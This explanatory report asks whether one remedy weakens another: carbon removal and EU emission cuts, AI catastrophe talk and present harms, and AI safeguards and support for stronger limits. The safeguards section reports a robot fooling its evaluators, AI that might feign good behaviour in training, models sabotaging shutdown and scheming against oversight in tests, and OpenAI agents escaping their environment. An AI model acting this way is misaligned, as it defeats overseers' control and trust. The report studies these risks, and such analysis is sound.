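Policymakers don't have to wait for this evidence before taking precautions. Grant and colleagues calculated how fast the world should cut emissions if carbon removal might fail. With a 20% chance of failure, the best level of carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 fell from about 29 billion tonnes to about 12 billion, almost as low as if removal didn't exist. In the model, warming could not stay within 1.75°C if planners waited and removal then failed, so the plan had to allow for failure even when it was unlikely. A real government can miss a target by a little, so the case for hedging is less extreme in practice. Across all their runs, a 20% chance of failure justified extra cuts of 3 to 17 billion tonnes in 2030.

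The most popular safeguard is to set separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, write that requiring both at once, but separately, could help prevent mitigation deterrence while still helping removal grow. The World Resources Institute also recommends separate targets, and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has pointed to them as a way to avoid substituting removal for cuts.

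A hypothetical example shows what separate targets for emissions and carbon removal can do. Two countries each emitted 100 units in 1990 and want net emissions of 10 by 2040. The first has a single net target and plans to rely heavily on removal. The second has a limit of 13 on its emissions and a separate goal of removing 3.

| | Single net target | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Planned emissions | 18 | 13 |
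| Planned removal | 8 | 3 |
| Planned net emissions | 10 | 10 |
| Net emissions if half the removal arrives | 14 | 11.5 |
| Net emissions if no removal arrives | 18 | 13 |

The second country does better both when removal fails and when it exceeds expectations. If each country removes 4 units more than planned, the first can let its emissions rise to 22 and still meet its target, while the second must keep its emissions at 13 and reaches net emissions of 6.

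But the second country is safer if removal fails mainly because its emissions limit is strict. If it had set separate targets of 18 for emissions and 8 for removal, failure would have hurt it as badly as the first country. Separate targets let critics see and challenge a country's reliance on removal, and they prevent the country from increasing that reliance later. But they don't make a government choose an ambitious target or keep one.

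Other safeguards limit what a removal can replace. Carbon Gap's *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (2023) suggests requiring "like-for-like" compensation. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels affects the climate for centuries, so under this rule a company could offset it only with storage that lasts as long, such as burial underground, and not with trees that may burn down in 30 years. Carbon Gap also wants governments to regulate companies' climate claims.

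Officials and companies often say that the world must both cut emissions and remove carbon, without saying how much of each. *Beyond 'doing both'* recommends stating that removal can play only a small part, and specifying which emissions must fall and when. This would make vague promises easier to criticise, but the article doesn't test whether it changes policy, and it doesn't present better wording as a complete solution.

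### The EU's 2040 target and carbon market

The EU considered separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal but rejected them. Its 2040 target is a net cut of 90% from 1990 levels, and up to 5 percentage points of this can come from international carbon credits. The EU must achieve the remaining 85% or more domestically, but some of that can be carbon removal.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had asked companies, campaigners and others whether they preferred one target or two. Brad and colleagues report that only 21.2% of respondents wanted a single net target, and that businesses made up 81.2% of that group, led by fossil fuel companies, energy-intensive industries and chemical firms. But most of the businesses that responded favoured separate targets, including the oil company BP and carbon removal start-ups, which wanted a guaranteed market. Respondents to a consultation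 aren't a representative sample, but the pattern suggests that the firms with the most to gain from substitution were the keenest to keep it possible.

Brad and colleagues think the Commission chose a single target because it wanted simpler rules, worried about industrial competitiveness, and thought flexibility would help keep political support for an ambitious headline figure. If the last reason was sound, separate targets might have led to a weaker overall goal, and the single target could have been worth its risks, but nobody can make that comparison either.

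The next decision is whether to allow removal into the ETS. Sultani, Osorio and colleagues (2026) argue in *How the EU can utilize its carbon market* that a fixed cap should largely prevent deterrence within the market. Suppose the cap allows 100 tonnes, and companies plan to emit 110 because they expect to buy 10 tonnes of removal. If the removal fails, they still have only 100 permits. The permit price then rises until companies cut the other 10 tonnes, so total emissions stay at 100 tonnes.

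The argument fails if politicians respond to the high price by raising the cap. Sultani and colleagues think this could happen if companies expect cheap removal, put off cleaner equipment, and then face a sudden shortage of permits. Companies might exaggerate how cheap removal will become, since they know more about its costs than regulators do. Paying power stations to burn wood and bury the carbon dioxide could also encourage the destruction of old forests that the cap doesn't cover.

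The cap can still change. Under the current rules it would reach zero for power stations and factories by 2039. In July 2026 the Commission proposed lowering it more slowly, by 3.7% a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% a year from 2036 to 2040, instead of 4.4%, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reported that companies would also keep free permits for longer and could use international carbon credits from 2036. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that the EU was weakening the reform and putting the 2040 target at risk.

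This shows that the EU will loosen the cap when companies complain about costs. If carbon removal failed, loosening the cap would lead to extra emissions. A separate target for emissions cuts would face the same pressure. But this doesn't show that carbon removal delayed cuts, because the Commission's stated aim was to relieve pressure on industry, and there was not yet a large supply of removal that could fail.

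Some critics would therefore keep removal out of the ETS altogether. Sultani and colleagues prefer to admit it in stages. The EU would first settle how to certify removals, then allow limited amounts into the market, and lift the limits only once it had dealt with the main risks. They estimate that full access could pay for 68 to 86 million tonnes of removal a year by 2050 and roughly halve permit prices after that. Keeping removal out also has risks, because higher permit prices would make politicians more likely to loosen the cap.

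Europe could also end up with too little carbon removal. Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026) argue in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU* that the Commission's proposal offers too little incentive to expand the technology. On 2 December 2026 the Commission announced in *Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers* that a first group of companies had signed or planned purchases worth over €120 million from 13 projects. Even at €100 a tonne, an optimistic price for permanent removal today, €120 million would buy 1.2 million tonnes in total, less than 2% of what Sultani and colleagues expect the market to deliver every year by 2050.

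## Does talk of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is that warnings about human extinction draw attention and effort away from the harm AI already does. It could be true of individuals, of institutions such as newspapers, charities and legislatures, or of both. Experiments have tested the claim about individuals fairly directly, but the evidence on institutions, like the record of climate policy, cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

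### The case that catastrophe is a distraction

The argument that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*.

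The strongest version of the argument assumes only that the political agenda is crowded and that companies know their own interests. It is compatible with warnings about extinction being sincere and voters still caring about bias. A law that makes companies test hiring software for bias costs them money now, while a law about far more powerful systems may cost them nothing for years, so they have a reason to prefer talk of catastrophe. *Nature*'s editors saw other advantages for companies, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises. In the editors' view, talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race each other and investors to fund the race. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes people with other views of the risks.

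Price replies that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

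This is a good reason to pay some attention to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that doing so takes no attention away from present harms. If it does take some away, the loss might be justified, just as a second climate remedy can justify somewhat smaller emissions cuts. Whether it is justified depends on how likely catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree about that far more than about how attention works. Someone who thinks the chance is practically zero will regard any attention to it as wasted. Price argues that good regulation has to deal with both catastrophe and present harms.

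### A reply to each premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of the distraction argument explicitly. The argument is that talk of catastrophe has four effects, which are assumed to distract people from present harms. The researchers ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of catastrophe caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect of talk about catastrophe | Main reply |
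|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation | Their influence comes from money and existing power; tobacco and energy executives had it too, and usually played risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also respond to present failures, as when Google's chief executive called biased results from its image generator "unacceptable" |
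| Politicians write laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They add that even if all four effects were real, concern about present harms might not fall, because attention to one danger from AI can spread to others.

The reply about investment is convincing, because ChatGPT gave investors a much better reason to spend money than a warning about extinction did. The replies about companies are weaker. The argument holds if companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid rules they dislike, even if that talk didn't create their power. A few examples of companies apologising for present failures don't show that they never do this.

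Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could distract the public by talking only about systems that don't exist yet while playing down current harms. They also accept that some work on present harms, such as removing biased material from training data, might do little to prevent catastrophe, so the two can compete for effort. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, not that it is false. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so critics may not regard them as neutral.

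Companies and politicians can also use present harms to dismiss talk of catastrophe, and a company that wants no regulation can object to a bill by pointing to a danger it leaves out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and doubted the more speculative predictions. Newsom's reasons for the veto included the burden on California's AI companies and the bill's focus on the largest models, which he said overlooked risks from smaller, specialised ones.

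### What frightening headlines do to people's concern

The main experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

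In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that these ratings might combine how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

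The table shows the effects of the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
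| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible. Ratings of present harms also rose in six of the seven estimates, though only one increase was significant after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, these ratings should have fallen.

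The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which was not quite significant after the adjustment (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in Study 3 and found a small, non-significant rise. Judging from the published p-values, the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4.

The results of the two studies differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because half the people in Study 2 were British and each participant rated only one present harm, while the Americans in Study 3 rated them all. A rough average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points in the rated impact of present harms. The plausible range runs from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.05, so a small drop is still possible.

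Such a drop might reflect a new point of comparison rather than less concern. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate the impact of misinformation as 7 instead of 8 because it seems smaller next to extinction. In Study 2, people who read the catastrophe headlines also rated present harms as somewhat *more* likely, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest in them.

The experiments also limit how large any distraction effect is likely to be. In Study 3, the headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause catastrophe by 0.31 points out of ten. If total concern were fixed and all of that increase came from concern about present harms, the rating for present harms should have fallen by about as much. The plausible range for the change in that rating runs from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.4. A one-for-one trade is therefore unlikely, but the rating for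 present harms could still have fallen by about a third as much as the catastrophe rating rose.

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Participants rated present harms as more likely and more within AI's power, but people can worry a good deal about something they think is unlikely. Participants also rated the impact of both about the same, which is a strange result if catastrophe includes human extinction. A scale that stops at 10 leaves them little room to rate extinction as thousands of times worse than a wave of misinformation.

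The control group read nothing, which limits what the results can show about the effects of news coverage. Reading any five headlines about AI might make its dangers more vivid. But a newspaper with room for one AI story has to choose between catastrophe and present harms, so the relevant comparison is between people who read about one and people who read about the other, as with Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's climate texts.

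Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI and, in Study 2, for AI policies, but their article's main text doesn't report the effects on either. It also doesn't estimate whether headlines about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe, though some people who work on catastrophic risk complain that they do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

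Reading five headlines is also a brief exposure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much stronger one, a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. The published results cover only views on catastrophe. Researchers could test the distraction hypothesis much more rigorously than with headlines by also asking such an audience about bias and job losses, and comparing its answers with those of people who heard a different talk.

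### Why the most popular message can't show distraction

Campaigners face the more practical question of what to talk about if they want people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

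Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They hope the resulting pressure will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything compelling, but for the same reason it can't show whether one message weakens another. Suppose one person would be 90% likely to sign a petition after reading about jobs and 80% likely after reading about extinction, and another would be 10% and 5% likely. Both pick the jobs message, so their answers are identical. If an extinction message made everyone more willing to act on every AI issue, jobs could still come first by the same margin.

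To detect whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about jobs, researchers would need to have one group read about jobs alone and another read about both, then compare how many people in each group took action on jobs. In the message test, everyone saw a random mixture of themes, and nobody had to take any action, such as signing a petition.

The ranking is also weaker evidence about catastrophe messages than it seems. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are a catastrophic risk, did moderately well. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can change a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

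### People who fear one AI risk tend to fear others

Surveys show that people who worry more about AI catastrophe also worry more about present harms. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, we might expect the reverse. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. The table gives estimates from the paper's model of how many people strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable.

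| "AI will lead to more misinformation" | Strongly fear that AI will become uncontrollable |
|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 19% |
| Somewhat disagree | 22% |
| Somewhat agree | 29% |
| Strongly agree | 56% |

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined US respondents' answers to eight questions about AI concerns into a single scale with a reliability of 0.87. This implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of questions, so people who worried about one use of AI tended to worry about the others. The paper's examples are mostly everyday concerns, such as losing a job or falling for an AI-generated scam call, so the result is stronger evidence that present worries go together than that people who have them also fear catastrophe.

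A general dislike of AI could produce much of this pattern. In the German survey, 64% of people who strongly doubted that AI would make life easier also strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly expected an easier life. Some people also tend to choose the ends of a scale. Strong fear of uncontrollable AI was more common among people who strongly agreed (50%) or strongly disagreed (44%) that AI's work would become indistinguishable from human work than among those with milder views (26%).

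Correlations like these can't rule out distraction. Suppose Anna rates her worry about both catastrophe and bias at 8 out of 10, and Ben rates his at 3. A frightening documentary then moves Anna to 9 for catastrophe and 7 for bias, and Ben to 4 and 2. The documentary has distracted both of them from bias, but Anna still worries more than Ben about each danger, so a survey would still find that the two worries go together. The headline experiments are better evidence because they compare randomly assigned groups.

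### News, money and laws

For evidence beyond individual opinions, Swoboda and colleagues rely on data about searches, funding and policy that Grunewald gathered in 2023, after a spring full of news about AI and extinction. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after that news. But interest in AI as a whole was growing fast, which could have hidden a drop in attention to these topics caused by talk of extinction, so Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. Most topics then showed no clear effect. Interest in extinction seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and to reduce searches for copyright by about as much. The method works only if nothing else drove both searches about extinction and searches about these topics, which is unlikely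 in a year with so much AI news.

Funding for work on present harms grew too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make it hard to argue that the money disappeared, but they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. One foundation's grants are also a small part of the total.

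The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023, is the clearest case of catastrophe taking up a limited agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms. If the alternative was a summit on AI in general, the focus on catastrophe seems to have drawn attention away from present harms, but without the fear of catastrophe there might have been no summit.

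American policymakers gave present harms considerable attention in the same period. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, later said it had been wrong. Narayanan thought campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's policy work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

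News articles also covered present harms more often than catastrophe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count towards several categories. Among American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms and 31% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, about the same share as failures of AI safety.

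Even that last figure overstates the coverage of catastrophe, because it includes ordinary failures such as chatbots with weak safeguards. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about these failures, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues combined nearly three years of articles, so their totals can't show whether stories about bias became rarer in weeks when extinction was in the news. They also had to leave out paywalled articles.

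The risk of extinction may never have held enough public attention to displace much concern about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the British summit. Despite two years of warnings about extinction, searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

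Experts' priorities are similarly spread out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous AI capabilities received 21.6%. A five-year horizon favours nearer dangers, but there is no sign that one catastrophic scenario has crowded out everything else. In a separate survey of AI researchers, only 3% were most worried about existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

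Lobbying and public indifference may hinder action on present harms, such as biased software, and on catastrophe more than the two concerns hinder each other. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, including its measures on bias and fraud. Trippenbach and colleagues describe an administration inclined to speed AI up, a powerful technology lobby, and new political funds set up to elect legislators who would avoid regulating it. They also found that the public ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

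## Do AI safeguards weaken support for stronger limits?

Researchers have hardly tested whether AI safeguards, such as checking models before release and training them to refuse dangerous requests, weaken support for stronger limits. The evidence comes from a few surveys, the views of people in the AI industry, and studies of voluntary promises by companies in other industries.

### How safeguards could mislead people

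Apart from the dangerous valley, Guest and colleagues worry that safeguards could give people a false sense of security. They worry especially about the people who decide whether to release a system, such as executives and regulators.

These people might misjudge a particular system. In one case Guest and colleagues cite, researchers tried to train a robot to grasp an object, but it moved its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging its performance. A more capable AI might deliberately behave well in training so that its developer releases it. Guest and colleagues called this hypothetical in 2023, but researchers have since seen leading models sabotage shutdown instructions and scheme against oversight in tests, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Safeguards can also be incomplete. A model might refuse to help with dangerous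 viruses but still help with other pathogens, and an executive who had seen only the refusals would think it safe.

People might also assume that whatever works on today's AI will work on later systems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, openly misbehaved after its release. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have prevented this with an existing training technique, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The technique might not work on more capable systems, and if Sydney had behaved well, people might have thought the problem was solved. Its misbehavior made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. But this is a weak reason to leave a chatbot unsafe, because a company can fix it and also say that the fix may not work on later systems. Guest and colleagues recommend being honest about such limits.

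Some companies might do safety work mainly for show, which Guest and colleagues call "safety-washing". This could improve a company's reputation or help it avoid regulation and boycotts. Outsiders would find it hard to detect, because the techniques that make an AI system safer often make it more useful too. Guest and colleagues suggest that outside auditors check companies' systems and that independent experts assess their safety claims. They also want companies to be able to change or withdraw a system after release, in case they have misjudged it.

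### What voters choose when safeguards are available

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between policies presented in pairs. In some pairs, one option was a ban.

| Choice | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |
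| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or require safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the data centre ban was 19 percentage points lower when the alternative included safeguards, although the wording of the ban was the same. For the ban on more powerful AI, the difference was 42 points.

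This pattern can arise without anyone becoming complacent, even though it looks like moral hazard. Suppose a voter prefers a data centre with safeguards to no data centre, and no data centre to one without safeguards. This voter will choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second without changing any opinion. Many voters seem to have views like these, since they preferred data centres with safeguards to those without by 73% to 6%. Rejecting the ban when safeguards are on offer is rational substitution unless the safeguards are worse than these voters think.

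The poll can't show whether voters overrated the safeguards, because the safeguards were guaranteed in the question. They included safety and security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers, such as retraining. A real law might leave some of these out, or they might not be enforced. Some people oppose a local data centre because of its noise or its use of electricity and water, which AI safeguards would not address. If the safeguards led these people to drop their opposition, that could be a sign of overrating. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people why they favoured the ban.

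The AI Policy Institute is not neutral about regulation, although it calls its research independent. It presented the poll as evidence of a "safety majority", and it wrote options that made safeguards attractive. In the question about advanced AI, for instance, the option without regulation made users solely responsible for illegal activity. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join.

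Other answers in the poll suggest that many voters want both safeguards and limits. When asked directly, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 48% both supported this limit and preferred safety standards to the ban on more powerful AI. Actual support for the limit may be lower than 82%, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

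To test moral hazard properly, researchers would randomly assign half the participants to read about safeguards, then ask everyone the same question about a ban without offering an alternative.

### An experiment on AI that might suffer

One experiment randomly assigned descriptions of safeguards, though the safeguards were meant to protect the AI system, not the public. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked participants to imagine working at a technology company ten years later and coming to believe that its largest AI model had experiences of its own. Some then read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some read that it had none, and the rest read nothing more. All participants said how much they supported the project.

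| What people read | Public: support the project | AI researchers: support the project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 54% |
| The company has safeguards | 48% | 56% |
| The company has no safeguards | 21% | 22% |

Telling people that there were no safeguards cut support by half or more. Support did not differ significantly between people who were told there were safeguards and people who were told nothing about them. Among the public, average support was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale in the group told there were safeguards. Judging from the published figures, the true effect was probably between zero and a rise of about 0.45 points.

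Safeguards may still reassure people despite this result. Participants who read nothing about safeguards may have assumed that a large company would have some, and so already been partly reassured. The description of the safeguards also mentioned painful experiences, which the shortest text did not. It may have made some people more worried about suffering and others less worried, leaving the average almost unchanged.

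The experiment also measured support for only one project, and a person can support a careful project while wanting strict laws for the whole industry. In another part of the survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, and 66% agreed that governments should now regulate AI systems with experiences. Dreksler and colleagues did not test whether hearing about safeguards changed support for regulation.

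### Trust in companies

If safeguards weaken support for regulation, trust in AI companies might be part of the reason. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted AI companies more tended to support strong regulation less. The link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how risky people thought AI was. This fits the idea that trust makes people feel safer and so want fewer rules. But people who already see little danger in AI may find its makers easier to trust.

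A much larger survey found no such link. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People's trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with their support for regulating AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of imaginary AI policies and asked which they preferred. The policies varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favoured safety. Putting governments in charge instead of companies made a difference of only about 3 points. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and companies, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies.

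This suggests that the public cares more about whether rules aim at safety than about who makes them. If so, a company promise that sounds strict might satisfy many people who would otherwise want a law. But voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and Americans in the seven-country survey also preferred government control. People probably think harder about who is in charge when asked directly than when comparing options that also differ in two other features.

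### The view from inside the companies

Many of the people who build AI safeguards have asked for stronger limits. If safeguards made people complacent, we might expect to see it in this group. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, so that it could be slowed if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement doesn't call for a pause.

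akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employees made up 533 of them, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and many researchers who work on safeguards.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also signed, later went further, writing that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI's safeguards had failed to stop its own agents from escaping their intended environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its development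 in response.

The statement shows that people can work on safeguards, know them well and still want stronger limits. It doesn't show how safeguards affect the average employee, because people who felt reassured had no reason to sign. Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was one reason Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were founded, so these companies probably attract unusually worried people. We also can't know what the signatories would have wanted if their companies had no safeguards, and some might have asked for an immediate halt.

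Companies also have commercial reasons to want limits that apply to everyone. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. An international agreement would remove that disadvantage and might be easier to plan for than sudden government action. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials became concerned about its capabilities. These motives make the statement weaker evidence of alarm, though they don't make the signatories insincere. Signing also demanded little of them and didn't oblige anyone to stop building more powerful systems.

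Safety research can even become a reason not to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a common argument for developing AI quickly, which is that researchers can learn to align very capable systems only by studying them, so slowing down would also delay alignment research. Someone who accepts this might oppose limits while believing that AI is extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument's conclusion, partly because they think a race would make safety research less likely to succeed.

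### What has kept the risk low so far?

Whether confidence in safeguards is justified depends partly on how much they have contributed to safety. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

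Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards would fail to stop such a model half the time. The overall risk is 0.5%. If the next model has the same safeguards but a 40% chance of being that capable, the risk rises to 20%. Anyone who had credited the safeguards with the first model's good record would expect the second to be about as safe. Guest and colleagues warn of this mistake when they describe people judging future AI by today's.

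The safety margin from models' limited capabilities may already be shrinking. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

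These reviews show that people could give safeguards too much credit, but not that anyone has done so or opposed a limit as a result. They also concern only one company, Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

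### Do voluntary promises reduce demand for laws?

AI companies have promised to take some precautions voluntarily, such as letting outsiders audit their models. The best evidence on whether such promises make people less interested in laws comes from environmental policy.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. They varied whether companies in the programme would use 70% or 30% recycled plastic, and whether all or half of the industry's companies took part.

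Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict rules. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra (2019) used the results to simulate political contests over regulation. Without voluntary action, supporters of regulation had the advantage in 68% of the simulations. That share fell to 4% when every company made a strong promise, and to 16% when every company made a weak one. Malhotra concluded that empty promises can work if a whole industry makes them.

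Later experiments found much less crowding out. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) tested real company campaigns in two preregistered studies with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulating the insecticides by about 3 points out of 100.

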